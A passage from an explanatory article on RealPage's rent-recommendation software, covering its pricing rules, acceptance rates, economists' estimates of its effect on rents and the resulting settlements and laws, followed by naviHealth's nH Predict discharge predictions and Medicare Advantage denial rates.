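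Some buildings have too little history for their own demand curve, so the software uses data from a similar building, which RealPage calls a surrogate. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80% of its properties. Two competing buildings that use the same surrogate will get similar curves and recommendations, and any error in the surrogate's data will affect both.

After the property manager sets the rent for a floor plan, the software calculates a price for each flat, move-in date and lease length. It adjusts this price for features such as a good view, for how long the flat has been vacant and for when the lease would end.

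### Rules that favoured increases

The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage also built in rules that held rents up. The software treated the lowest market rent as a hard floor and the highest as a soft ceiling, which it could exceed. If the peers charged between $1,800 and $2,200, the software might recommend $2,250 but never $1,750, however many flats stood empty.

The adjustment for lease endings also worked in only one direction, adding surcharges but never discounts. Landlords don't want many leases to end in the same month, because a glut of vacant flats pushes rents down. If too many would end twelve months later, the software raised the price of a twelve-month lease to nudge tenants towards eleven or thirteen months. A discount on the other lengths would have nudged them just as well.

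Another rule, the governor, compared the day's best price with the previous day's. The software recommended the new price if it was expected to bring in more revenue, and the recent average rent if it was expected to bring in less. Suppose that average is $2,000, the best price is equally likely to be $1,980 or $2,020 on any day, and a lower price always means less revenue. Without the governor, the daily ups and downs cancel out and the recommendations average $2,000. With it, the software replaces each $1,980 with $2,000 but keeps each $2,020, so the error is always upwards and the recommendations average $2,010. If the landlord accepts them, the recent average rises too, and the rent drifts towards $2,020.

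When the software predicted that a building could not fill as many flats as the landlord wanted, a rule called revenue protection lowered the target number of leases rather than the rent. In June 2023 a landlord with many empty flats complained to RealPage that "something in your model is broken". RealPage replied that the landlord would make more money by leasing fewer flats at higher rents.

That advice may have been good for the landlord. Nine flats at $2,300 bring in $20,700 a month, while ten at $2,050 bring in $20,500. Zillow's overpayments eventually appeared in its accounts, but a landlord who checked total revenue after following such advice would find nothing wrong. The loss would fall on the nine tenants who pay more and on the tenth, who has to look elsewhere.

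RealPage (2024) rejects this account in a public statement, saying that its software recommends increases, decreases and no change, that it never advises landlords to withhold vacant flats, and that buildings using it have fewer vacancies than the national average. The claim about withholding is compatible with the government's account of revenue protection, because a flat listed at $2,300 is still on the market even if nobody rents it. The lower vacancy rate is better evidence for RealPage, although its clients' buildings may differ from the average in other ways, such as location.

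### A property manager's morning

Each morning the landlord's property manager receives a recommended rent for every floor plan. She can accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. RealPage asked managers to finish this review by 9:30.

Suppose her building has eight floor plans. If she agrees with all eight recommendations, she can accept them in one step. If she disagrees with three, she has to deal with those one at a time and write a reason for each, even if she only wants to keep yesterday's rent. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, extra effort of this kind slightly reduced rejections.

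According to the Department of Justice, RealPage also told managers that they needed more than a preference for another price to reject a recommended rent, and had to name something the model could not account for, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building. This rule lets a manager correct an error specific to her building. But if the recommendations are 4% too high everywhere, she has no local fact to cite, only a sense that the rent is too high.

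Her reasons went to a pricing adviser, a RealPage employee who reviewed rents with the landlord. The adviser put the agreed rents into effect within an hour. If the adviser disagreed with an override, or if she wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising, the decision went to the landlord's regional manager, usually her boss. Some landlords had their own staff do the adviser's job, but those staff first had to take a RealPage course of several days and pass a written exam.

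Landlords who used the advisers also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to set leasing agents' commissions accordingly. A manager who raised concerns about empty flats was therefore citing a measure that her employer had agreed to treat as less important.

RealPage and some landlords had reasons to distrust staff judgement on rents. Jeffrey Roper, who helped develop YieldStar, told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that leasing agents felt too much empathy for tenants, which was one reason to stop them setting rents. In an early test in Houston, staff at the landlord Camden wanted to discount some townhouses because building work had closed the street behind them. YieldStar recommended higher rents instead, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. The staff were wrong, even though nearby construction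 was the kind of reason that RealPage later told managers to give when they rejected a recommendation.

One success recounted by a consultant on the project is weak evidence that the software's recommendations were usually better than the staff's judgment. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, told ProPublica that leasing "slowed down to a crawl" after YieldStar recommended steep rent increases. She and her colleagues asked their company for a review, and the company raised the rents more gradually. Lott thought the staff had been right in some cases and possibly wrong in others.

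### Auto-accept

Both programs also had an auto-accept setting, with default limits of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Landlords could change the limits or switch the setting off.

Landlords could also choose partial auto-accept, which applied recommendations that exceeded a limit only up to that limit. The Department of Justice gives the example of a 4% daily limit and a recommended increase of 5%. Ordinary auto-accept would leave this recommendation for someone to review, but partial auto-accept would automatically raise the rent by 4%, so most of the increase would take effect without review.

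Under the default limits, a $2,000 rent could rise by 3% on Monday and 3% on Tuesday, to about $2,122. The weekly limit would then allow only another 1.8% that week, to $2,160. But the next week would start from the higher rent. Over four weeks the limits would permit

1.08⁴ = 1.36,

an increase of 36%, to about $2,721. This is a ceiling and not what happened. To reach it, the software would have to recommend the largest permitted increase four weeks in a row, while its own demand curve would normally predict that tenants would go elsewhere. One landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% in eleven months with YieldStar, which is a steep rise but far slower than the limits allowed. The same limits would also permit a fall of 28% in four weeks.

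The limits compare each rent with a recent one, so they can stop a sudden jump, such as one caused by a typing error, but not a long series of moderate increases. A landlord could close this gap by also limiting the change over three months or a year.

RealPage wanted landlords to use auto-accept widely. In its guidance for new clients, it told staff to confirm that the setting was on. Its training material described a plan to build enough trust that clients would eventually set very wide limits on auto-accept, which RealPage equated with accepting all recommendations. If a landlord refused to use auto-accept, advisers were to suggest switching it on with limits of 0%, so that it would accept no changes. The adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

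These documents show what RealPage's staff aimed for, but not how many landlords complied. At least one large landlord had standard auto-accept settings. In January 2018 a director at Greystar, the country's largest property manager, sent the company's settings to a counterpart at a competitor, Willow Bridge, who had asked for them. They included the daily and weekly limits and the days on which Greystar used auto-accept.

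### What counts as acceptance

In October 2022 ProPublica reported that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations, according to former RealPage employees. Ryan Kimura, a former executive, said that property staff typically pushed back on 10–20%, which suggests they accepted the other 80–90%. Senator Warren's office soon repeated the 90% figure in a letter, and the attorney general of Washington, D.C., claimed in a lawsuit that landlords followed the recommended rents more than 90% of the time.

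RealPage said in June 2024 that the true rates were far lower, with landlords accepting less than half of the recommendations for new leases, according to its figures in Multifamily Dive, a trade publication. The Department of Justice had reason to prefer a high number, but it gives almost the same one: an average of 40–50% for new leases across the country between January 2017 and June 2023. That average uses RealPage's definition, which counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1% of it. The rate rises quickly under looser definitions.

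| Largest gap that counts as acceptance | Share of final rents | Rents that count if the software recommends $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40–50% | $1,980–2,020 |
| 2.5% | nearly 60% | $1,950–2,050 |
| 5% | more than 85% | $1,900–2,100 |

The two sides' numbers therefore need not conflict. A landlord who charges $1,930 when the software recommends $2,000 has rejected the recommendation by RealPage's definition but accepted it by the loosest one. The former employees may have been using something like the loosest definition, although their figure could also describe the most compliant landlords rather than the average. Kimura was counting pushback, which is a different measure. A manager may object to a recommendation but still end up within 1% of it after a call from the adviser, and changing a rent slightly may not count as pushing back.

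None of these rates measures how much the software influenced landlords' decisions. Rents seldom change much overnight, so even a manager who ignores the software will often set a rent close to its recommendation. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,030, a manager who keeps the old rent is still within 2.5% of the recommendation. If it recommends $2,010, she is within 1%, and her refusal counts as an acceptance even under RealPage's strict definition. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence that landlords followed the software's recommendations.

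The strict definition can also understate influence. Suppose a manager would have cut the rent to $1,900, but the software recommends $2,030 and she settles on $1,970. Her rent is 3% below the recommendation, so the definition counts it as a rejection. Yet she moved $70 of the $130 between her original figure and the recommendation, a weight of advice of 0.54. One RealPage employee said that the gap between the recommended and final rents measured influence better than a count of acceptances.

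The share of recommendations accepted also doesn't show how the accepted increases compound. If the software recommends a 2% increase every week and a manager accepts every other one, leaving the rent unchanged in the other weeks, her acceptance rate is 50%, but the rent is 12.6% higher after twelve weeks.

Some overrides left tenants paying more than the software recommended. At a meeting of YieldStar users in May 2021, a RealPage employee said that acceptance of the recommendations had grown by 11% in six months. One landlord replied that the model had been too slow to respond at about a third of its buildings, and that it was setting rents higher than the model recommended. In a rising market, a low acceptance rate can mean that landlords are raising rents faster than the software advises.

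### Rents after an override

The software could influence rents even if a manager overrode every recommendation. When she entered her own rent for a floor plan, the program used it to calculate the prices of individual flats and still applied the surcharges for lease endings.

Suppose the software recommends $2,050 and she enters $2,000. If many leases are due to end a year from now, the software might then add $40 to the price of a twelve-month lease. A tenant who wants to stay a year is quoted $2,040, while one who takes eleven months may still pay $2,000. The acceptance rates in the table all compare rents for floor plans, so none reflects the $40 increase.

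Landlords could not change the threshold that helped determine when the surcharges began, but they could choose whether the surcharges also depended on when competitors' leases would end. One of the largest landlords used this option at 98% of its properties.

A manager who overrides the software may still follow it indirectly. If managers of nearby buildings accept the recommended increases, neighbourhood rents go up, and she may raise hers to match. Economists have used rent data to estimate how much the software raised rents, but the size of the effect is disputed.

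### The freedom to reject

RealPage answers that landlords set their own rents, "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations, and never face punishment for declining them. Its own acceptance rate partly supports this. More than half of the final rents for new leases differed from the recommendation by over 1%, so many managers were clearly not accepting every recommendation. Kimura also regarded objections as normal. He told ProPublica that managers who accept every recommendation "basically have a blindfold on and are pushing a button".

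A manager can have the right to reject a recommendation even when the procedure makes rejecting it slow and awkward. Most people would rather avoid a call to their boss, even if it isn't a punishment. RealPage's settlement with the government now bars the company from impeding overrides, though landlords may still record the reasons for them.

Both sides agree that the software used some private data from competing landlords, and that landlords could refuse its recommendations and matched fewer than half of them by RealPage's definition. No court has ruled on how much pressure managers were under or whether the software's design was unlawful. Renters who brought a separate case also settled, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved the deal in October. The settlement's official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage,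 Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right.

Landlords noticed some bad recommendations. In 2023 one asked RealPage why AIRM recommended higher rents at a building with too many vacancies while competing buildings were lowering theirs. The landlord could see the conflict because the vacancies and the competitors' rents were both reasons not to raise rents. A bad recommendation is much harder to spot when a building is nearly full and its competitors are also raising rents. The manager can check that a $50 increase keeps the rent within the market range, but if competitors use the same software, its earlier recommendations have already helped set that range.

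## What the recommendations did to rents and how courts and lawmakers responded

Estimating how much more tenants paid because of RealPage's software requires a comparison with rents set without it; acceptance rates aren't enough. In the most detailed comparison, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month, or 1.4%, to the rent of each flat it priced in 2019. They also found that the software lowered rents during the recession ten years earlier.

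Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly data on asking rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats in 50 metropolitan areas. No register lists the landlords who use pricing software, so the researchers identified users from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles. By 2019 landlords used the software in a quarter of the buildings, which held a third of the flats. Nearly all of those buildings used YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing program that RealPage bought in December 2017.

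The data list each building's manager only as of 2019, so some buildings count as users too early, which probably makes the measured differences too small. The data also end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020.

### Faster pricing and coordinated pricing

Software could help landlords react faster to demand, cutting rents sooner when it falls and raising them sooner when it recovers. It could also lead its users to charge the rents that maximise their combined profit, as a single owner of all their buildings would. Calder-Wang and Kim call this second effect coordination, whether or not anyone agreed to it.

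Rents and vacancies in a recession can help show whether landlords who follow the recommendations are reacting faster to the market or coordinating with each other. Landlords who react faster would charge less than their neighbours and fill more flats, while landlords who coordinate would charge at least as much and fill fewer. In a boom, both would lead to higher rents and more empty flats.

In 2009, during the recession, buildings with the software charged about 3.7% less than similar buildings without it in the same metropolitan area, or $56 less on a $1,500 rent. In 2015 they charged about 2.7% more, or $41 more on the same rent. The 2009 result suggests that the software did not always push rents up, although RealPage may have changed its rules since.

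Occupancy fits the pattern less well. From 2014 to 2018, occupancy in users' buildings was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in similar buildings, or one or two more empty flats in a building of 200. In 2009 it was 0.4 points higher, but the margin of error was large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

### Neighbourhoods with many users

Calder-Wang and Kim then compared users with one another. If the software only made pricing faster, users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more neighbours adopt it. If it coordinated users, their rents should rise and their occupancy should fall, because a larger group has more power over the local market.

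They found the pattern expected from coordination. When the share of a neighbourhood's flats priced by YieldStar was 10 percentage points higher, YieldStar users charged 0.4% more and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the same difference in share went with rents 0.7% higher and occupancy 0.6 points lower among its users. A larger share for the other program made no clear difference to either group's rents.

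Higher costs could explain this without any coordination. If running a building became more expensive in the neighbourhoods where the software spread, landlords there would have charged more and let fewer flats. Strong local demand can't easily explain the pattern, since demand would have filled flats as well as raising rents.

### Joint or separate profits

To deal with costs, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how renters in ten cities choose a home. Each landlord who uses a program sets rents to maximise

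own profit + τ × profit of the program's other users.

If τ is 0, landlords compete, and if τ is 1, they act like one owner.

Outsiders cannot see a building's costs, but they can estimate them with the model. Given how renters respond to rents, each value of τ implies a markup, the rent minus the cost of letting one more flat. Subtracting the markup from the actual rent gives that cost. If τ is right, the estimated cost should not depend on how many similar buildings compete nearby, because a new rival affects the rent a landlord can charge but not the cost of a repair. Calder-Wang and Kim checked which value of τ came closer to meeting this condition.

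For 2009 to 2017, a model in which users of the same program maximized their joint profits fit the data better than one in which each maximized its own. The paper's results table gives test statistics of 2.82 for RealPage's users and 2.21 for LRO's, both above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The paper's text gives 2.93 and 2.67, which lead to the same conclusion. There was no clear sign of coordination between users of the two programs. After RealPage bought LRO, the statistic for full coordination among all their users was 1.48, below the threshold.

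A test like this picks the better of two models, and both may be wrong. The $25 is the difference between full coordination and none, so it may be too high, since the test also favoured partial coordination over none. Calder-Wang and Kim think it is more likely too low, because other landlords can raise their rents when users do.

### Why the estimate is $25 and not $53

The increase is small because few tenants who leave a building move to another with the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79 of every 100 move to housing outside their data, such as houses and small buildings. If the program priced 16% of the flats in their data, which is roughly half of those with pricing software in the ten cities, three or four of the other 21 tenants would move to a building that also uses it.

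A landlord who maximises joint profit counts those three or four as kept. In the model, a typical building loses about 3.26% of its tenants when it raises rent by 1%, which implies a markup of $1,800/3.26, or about $550, on an $1,800 flat. Keeping 3.4% of that markup is worth about $19, so the landlord can afford to charge roughly that much more. This estimate ignores how users respond to one another's increases, but it is close to the full model's $25.

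Calder-Wang and Kim gave a figure of $53 in slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference the same month, and the paper includes both numbers. The estimated increase is $25 if YieldStar's users coordinate only with one another and LRO's users do the same, and $53 if RealPage coordinates all of them. Treating all the users as one group roughly doubles the number of tenants who stay within the group, and so roughly doubles the increase. The $25 figure is better supported, because the test did not clearly support full coordination after the merger and RealPage says that it kept the two programs' databases separate.

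The yearly total in the paper also needs correcting. RealPage's programs, including LRO, priced about 4.2 million flats in 2023, which gives

$24.9 × 4.2 million × 12 ≈ $1.26 billion.

Calder-Wang and Kim correctly calculate a monthly total of $105 million, but their annual figure of about $1.5 billion is a fifth too high. The corrected annual total, about $1.26 billion, is still a rough estimate because they applied a 2019 average from ten cities to the whole country in 2023.

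### The Council of Economic Advisers' estimate

In late 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a higher estimate of $70 a month per flat, or 4% of rent. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion.

The calculation, described in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*, starts from two elasticities, which measure the percentage of tenants lost when rents rise by 1%. The Council used −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartment buildings together, because tenants have fewer alternatives when every building raises its rent. For the users of one program, it took a point between the two according to the program's share of a city's flats. If the share is 20%, the elasticity is

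−4.79 + 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93) = −4.22.

A landlord who maximises profit charges a markup equal to the rent divided by the size of the elasticity. If the rent is $1,800, the markup is $427 and the cost is $1,373. A landlord with the same cost who set the rent alone, facing the elasticity of −4.79, would charge

$1,373 / (1 − 1/4.79) ≈ $1,736,

so coordination adds $64. The Council repeated this kind of calculation for each metropolitan area, using Zillow's index of rents.

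This estimate doesn't independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's. The Council took both elasticities from their 2024 draft and cited their research as evidence for its assumption that landlords coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the elasticities to −3.26 and −1.30, which would raise the $64 in the example to $109.

The two methods give different estimates of how many tenants who leave one building stay within the group. If all buildings were alike, the Council's elasticities would mean that about 60% of tenants who leave one apartment building move to another (1 − 1.93/4.79), compared with the 21% that Calder-Wang and Kim now estimate. Calder-Wang and Kim's own revised elasticities also imply 60% by this arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with their 21%, perhaps because real buildings differ so much. The size of the effect is less certain than a figure like $24.9 suggests.

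### RealPage's reply and other explanations

RealPage says that its software "prioritizes a property's internal rent data" when recommending whether to raise, lower or keep a rent. The company says the software uses other landlords' data to estimate how sensitive renters are to price, and from that, how large the change should be.

Under that account, rents could still be too high everywhere. Suppose the right rent for a landlord acting alone is $1,800 and the true elasticity is −3.26. If the software estimates −3.16, a 3% error, it will recommend about $1,825. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the software, list such mistakes among the possible causes. For example, a simple analysis of past rents and leases tends to understate how many tenants a rent increase drives away. The whole $25 could then be a shared error that nobody intended, though landlords would have little reason to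 complain about higher rents.

From 2012 on, buildings using pricing software had slightly more empty flats than similar buildings in the same metropolitan area, though RealPage's clients may have fewer vacancies than the national average.

Landlords whose buildings are full have little to gain from coordinating. A landlord with no empty flats can't take a rival's tenants by charging less, so it already charges the highest rent at which the building stays full. Coordination could raise that rent only if landlords left more flats empty. Buildings in the ten cities were about 95% full on average, which is a good reason to expect a small effect. Calder-Wang and Kim partly account for this, because costs in their model rise steeply as a building fills up. Users did have extra empty flats, which a little coordination would produce, but this doesn't prove that they coordinated.

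Sharing information could also raise rents without coordination. A landlord that learns its rivals are nearly full has good reason to charge more, even if it cares only about its own profit. LRO relied mainly on data that landlords entered, which was sometimes private, and did not use RealPage's pooled lease data. Yet its users' rents also fit a model of landlords maximizing joint profits better than one of each landlord maximizing its own. Either pooled private data is not the only cause of the pattern, or the test partly reflects something other than coordination.

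### Why one rent would not reveal the effect

Suppose a manager approves a rent of $1,825 for a flat that would have cost $1,800 without coordination. A better view can easily add more than $25 to a flat's rent, and many nearby rents include the same increase from coordination.

She would need to compare her rent with one in a similar market without the software, and such markets can be hard to find. In Irvine, California, 72 of the 78 buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data used pricing software by 2019. The owners of the other six could still raise their rents as their neighbours did.

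A signed lease doesn't show how the recommendation affected the rent either. If a tenant signs at $1,825, the lease seems to confirm that the rent was right, and it becomes part of the data for later recommendations.

The landlord would see only a rise in total revenue, of $60,000 a year in a building of 200 flats. To find the effect on rents, someone who cares what tenants pay has to compare many landlords, including some who don't use the software. Calder-Wang and Kim did this with 15 years of data, and their answer still depends on a model of what rents would otherwise have been.

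### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice changes both the data behind the recommendations and the rules that turn the data into rents.

The software may no longer use private data from buildings with other owners to calculate a rent, with two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has nothing comparable, the software can use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for competing buildings. RealPage can also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

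The rules for training are looser. RealPage may still train its models on competing landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in effect. It may use the rents in that data only to train the model that predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer. Its current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on such data may not distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.

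The settlement also reverses several of the rules that, according to the government, favoured higher rents.

| Feature | Before, according to the government | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept | Came with default limits | Each user must set the limits |
| Market range | Recommendations could go above the top but not below the bottom | Users can allow them to go equally far in both directions |
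| Governor | Favoured increases | Limits on increases and decreases must match, and the user sets them |
| Revenue protection | Lowered the target number of leases to support rents | RealPage may not lower the target, except to round it |

Under the settlement, RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own staff for persuading them to. Its advisers may not pass on one landlord's private data to another, and its user meetings may not include discussion of pricing strategies. A monitor can inspect the code for three years, or up to four and a half if the government extends the term. The settlement expires after seven years, but the Department of Justice can end it after four.

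These changes should remove some of the upward bias. For example, if a $20 fall counts as much as a $20 rise, recommendations no longer drift upwards as they did under the governor. But the new rules for software features don't mention the one-way surcharges for lease endings, although the software can no longer base them on when competitors' private leases end. Landlords across the country will still share the same trained models and any errors in them.

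The monitor's job is to check the data and features, not to measure the effect on rents, so RealPage could comply in full while its users' rents remained a percent or two too high. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a group favouring tougher antitrust enforcement criticised the deal, but the government told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem.

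### Settlements with landlords and renters

Several of the landlords in the government's lawsuit settled separately. The *Final Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina bars Greystar from using commercial pricing software trained on other owners' private data. Greystar may still use any program that complies with RealPage's own terms, including one trained on year-old data from competitors. The Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge in July 2026.

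States and cities brought their own claims. LivCor, another landlord, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The District of Columbia reached $9.3 million in deals with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

The largest payment goes to renters. Their lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced class settlements of $359,925,000 in July. Strupp reported that the court's approval appears in a filing of 15 October. According to Angeion Group, the class includes anyone who rented a flat directly from a landlord at a property licensed for YieldStar, AIRM or LRO between October 2018 and November 2025.

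The settlements come to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million flats, before lawyers' fees. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month held throughout those seven years, renters paid about $2,100 extra per flat, and the settlements return about 4% of that. The settlements may still have been reasonable, because the renters could have lost at trial and received nothing. Greystar, like RealPage and the defendants in the renters' case, admitted no wrongdoing.

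### New York and California

These settlements bind only the companies that signed them. General antitrust law covers other companies too, but a violation normally requires an agreement between competitors. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels, a federal appeals court held that buying the same pricing software is not enough by itself. New York and California passed laws in October 2025 that make such cases easier to bring.

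New York's law applies only to housing and targets software that collects rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other lease terms. Landlords can break the law by setting rents based on these recommendations if they know what the software does or recklessly disregard it, even if they are free to reject every recommendation. The law applies to public as well as private data, so it covers more than RealPage's federal settlement does. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech.

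California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing software in every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately bans coercing anyone to adopt an algorithm's recommended price. It also lets plaintiffs start a case with less evidence that competitors did not act independently. Whether a company violated the ban on coercion would depend largely on how hard it was for staff to reject a recommended price. A court would have to decide whether requiring written reasons and calling the manager's boss amount to coercion or are only a nuisance.

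## Predicted discharge dates and the care a health insurer refused

The company naviHealth manages nursing-home care for health insurers. Its case managers reportedly risked losing their jobs if patients stayed longer than the software predicted, whereas a property manager who rejected RealPage's recommended rent risked a call to her boss.

naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, is the largest company in Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get it through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed sum per member and must cover whatever ordinary Medicare covers. An insurer that pays for less care keeps more of that sum.

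Much of the money at stake is in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after leaving hospital. In 2022 ordinary Medicare paid an average of $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home that provides short-term rehabilitation), compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

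### How nH Predict estimates a stay

naviHealth's program, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then estimates what care the patient will need, for how many days, and when she can go home, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

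A predicted discharge date describes a group of patients better than it describes any one of them. Suppose that similar patients need 17 days of care on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days. If the number of days is normally distributed, half of them need more than 17 days and about one in six needs more than 23. A family can still use the estimate to plan for a return home, but an insurer that stops paying on day 17 will stop too early for half of these patients.

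### From a prediction to an appeal

In March 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at the medical news site STAT, described what happened to Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. When she entered a nursing home in June 2019, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days.

A naviHealth case manager normally tracks a patient's progress against the target date. If the manager thinks coverage should end, a medical director reviews the file. In Walter's case, naviHealth repeatedly cited the prediction in its assessments. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited it again when asserting that she had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress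 or use the toilet without help.

Patients receive a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before payment stops, and they can appeal to an outside reviewer. Walter fought her denial for more than a year before a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care. By then she had spent her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

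Walter's file contained the evidence against this denial, so a medical director who set the prediction aside and read the notes could have reached the judge's conclusion without checking any other patient's records.

### How a 1% target turns a forecast into a rule

STAT later obtained documents in which naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to Ars Technica. One case manager, Amber Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

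One percent of 17 days is four hours. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, calls this an overall target, so naviHealth presumably applied it to averages and not to every patient. Even so, a case manager could rarely meet it by leaving patients to recover at their own pace. Suppose she has 30 patients a month, all with a prediction of 17 days, and the prediction is right on average. If their needs have a standard deviation of 6 days, the standard error of her monthly average is

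6/√30 ≈ 1.1 days,

or more than 6% of the predicted stay. Her average will fall within 1% of the prediction in only about one month in eight. If the company objects only to stays that are too long, she will still miss the target in almost half of all months. To meet it reliably, she has to make the stays fit the predictions.

Across 10,000 patients, the same variation would largely cancel out, so the company would need to shorten stays to meet the target only if its predictions were too low on average. But a manager with 30 patients is under pressure to shorten them even when the predictions are accurate.

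A forecast that is right on average also becomes biased if an insurer uses it as a limit. Patients who recover early go home early, while those who recover late lose their coverage on day 17. In this example, the slower half lose an average of

6√(2/π) ≈ 4.8 days

each, which is 2.4 days per patient over the whole group, or 14% of the care they needed. RealPage's governor had a similar effect on rents, because it let increases through and blocked decreases. The loss would be smaller if managers balanced some long stays against short ones, as a target for averages allows.

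Ending stays on the predicted date also removes the evidence needed to check the prediction. If a patient predicted to stay 17 days leaves on day 17 because her coverage has ended, the prediction looks accurate in the record. If naviHealth adds such stays to its database, its later predictions will be closer to the earlier ones.

Some staff told STAT that the technology was overriding their medical judgment, especially when patients obviously still needed care. Automation bias can't explain why these employees followed the predictions, since they believed the predictions were wrong.

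### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and does not decide coverage. In 2023 a spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that the company bases coverage decisions on the terms of each member's plan and on criteria from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

This could be true of every formal decision, since insurers say that only a physician can issue a final denial on medical grounds. But by then, a target for case managers has already influenced which patients they refer to the physician and when. The physician may apply the right criteria to each file and still review far more files of patients who have just reached their predicted date.

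Shorter stays can also be good for patients. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites studies, mostly based on data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in ordinary Medicare and did as well or better. Those results support using less care on average, but they don't justify ending care for a patient who cannot yet walk to the toilet.

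### Denial rates from 2020 to 2022

The subcommittee's majority staff studied a different decision, made before the stay begins. Medicare Advantage insurers usually require prior authorization for post-acute care, which means the insurer has to approve the care in advance. The staff obtained figures from the three largest insurers for nursing homes, inpatient rehabilitation facilities (which provide more intensive therapy) and long-term acute care hospitals (which treat patients who are critically ill for a long time).

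| Insurer and year | Nursing homes | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 10.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare, 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| UnitedHealthcare, 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% |
| Humana, 2020 | 4.5% | 42.3% | 39.9% | about 20% |
| Humana, 2022 | 6.3% | 51.3% | 61.4% | about 25% |
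| CVS, 2020 | 19.0% | 37.9% | 66.0% | about 25% |
| CVS, 2022 | 19.7% | 48.1% | 72.5% | about 26% |

The subcommittee reported UnitedHealthcare's combined rates, and the counts in its appendix confirm them. In 2022 the company refused about 74,500 of 327,475 requests. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the same appendix.

UnitedHealthcare's combined refusal rate doubled in two years but was still slightly lower than its rivals' in 2022. It was lower partly because more of UnitedHealthcare's requests were for nursing homes, which all three insurers refused least often. UnitedHealthcare refused a larger share of requests than either rival for the two more expensive kinds of facility.

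The rise does not measure the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought naviHealth in May 2020, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these nursing-home requests. But Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, and in 2022 its denial rate for nursing homes was half UnitedHealthcare's. UnitedHealthcare also told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022, though, described a coordinator using the program "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare said this description was an error.

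UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software at the time. In 2021 one of its committees learned that a model for sorting requests had made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. This explanation may have been right in some cases, but an insurer that saves money on each denial has a reason to accept it too readily.

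### Why each denial could look defensible

Many criteria for post-acute care are matters of degree, such as whether an illness is complex enough to need further hospital care. Competent doctors can disagree about a borderline patient, and applying the criteria slightly more or less strictly affects many such patients.

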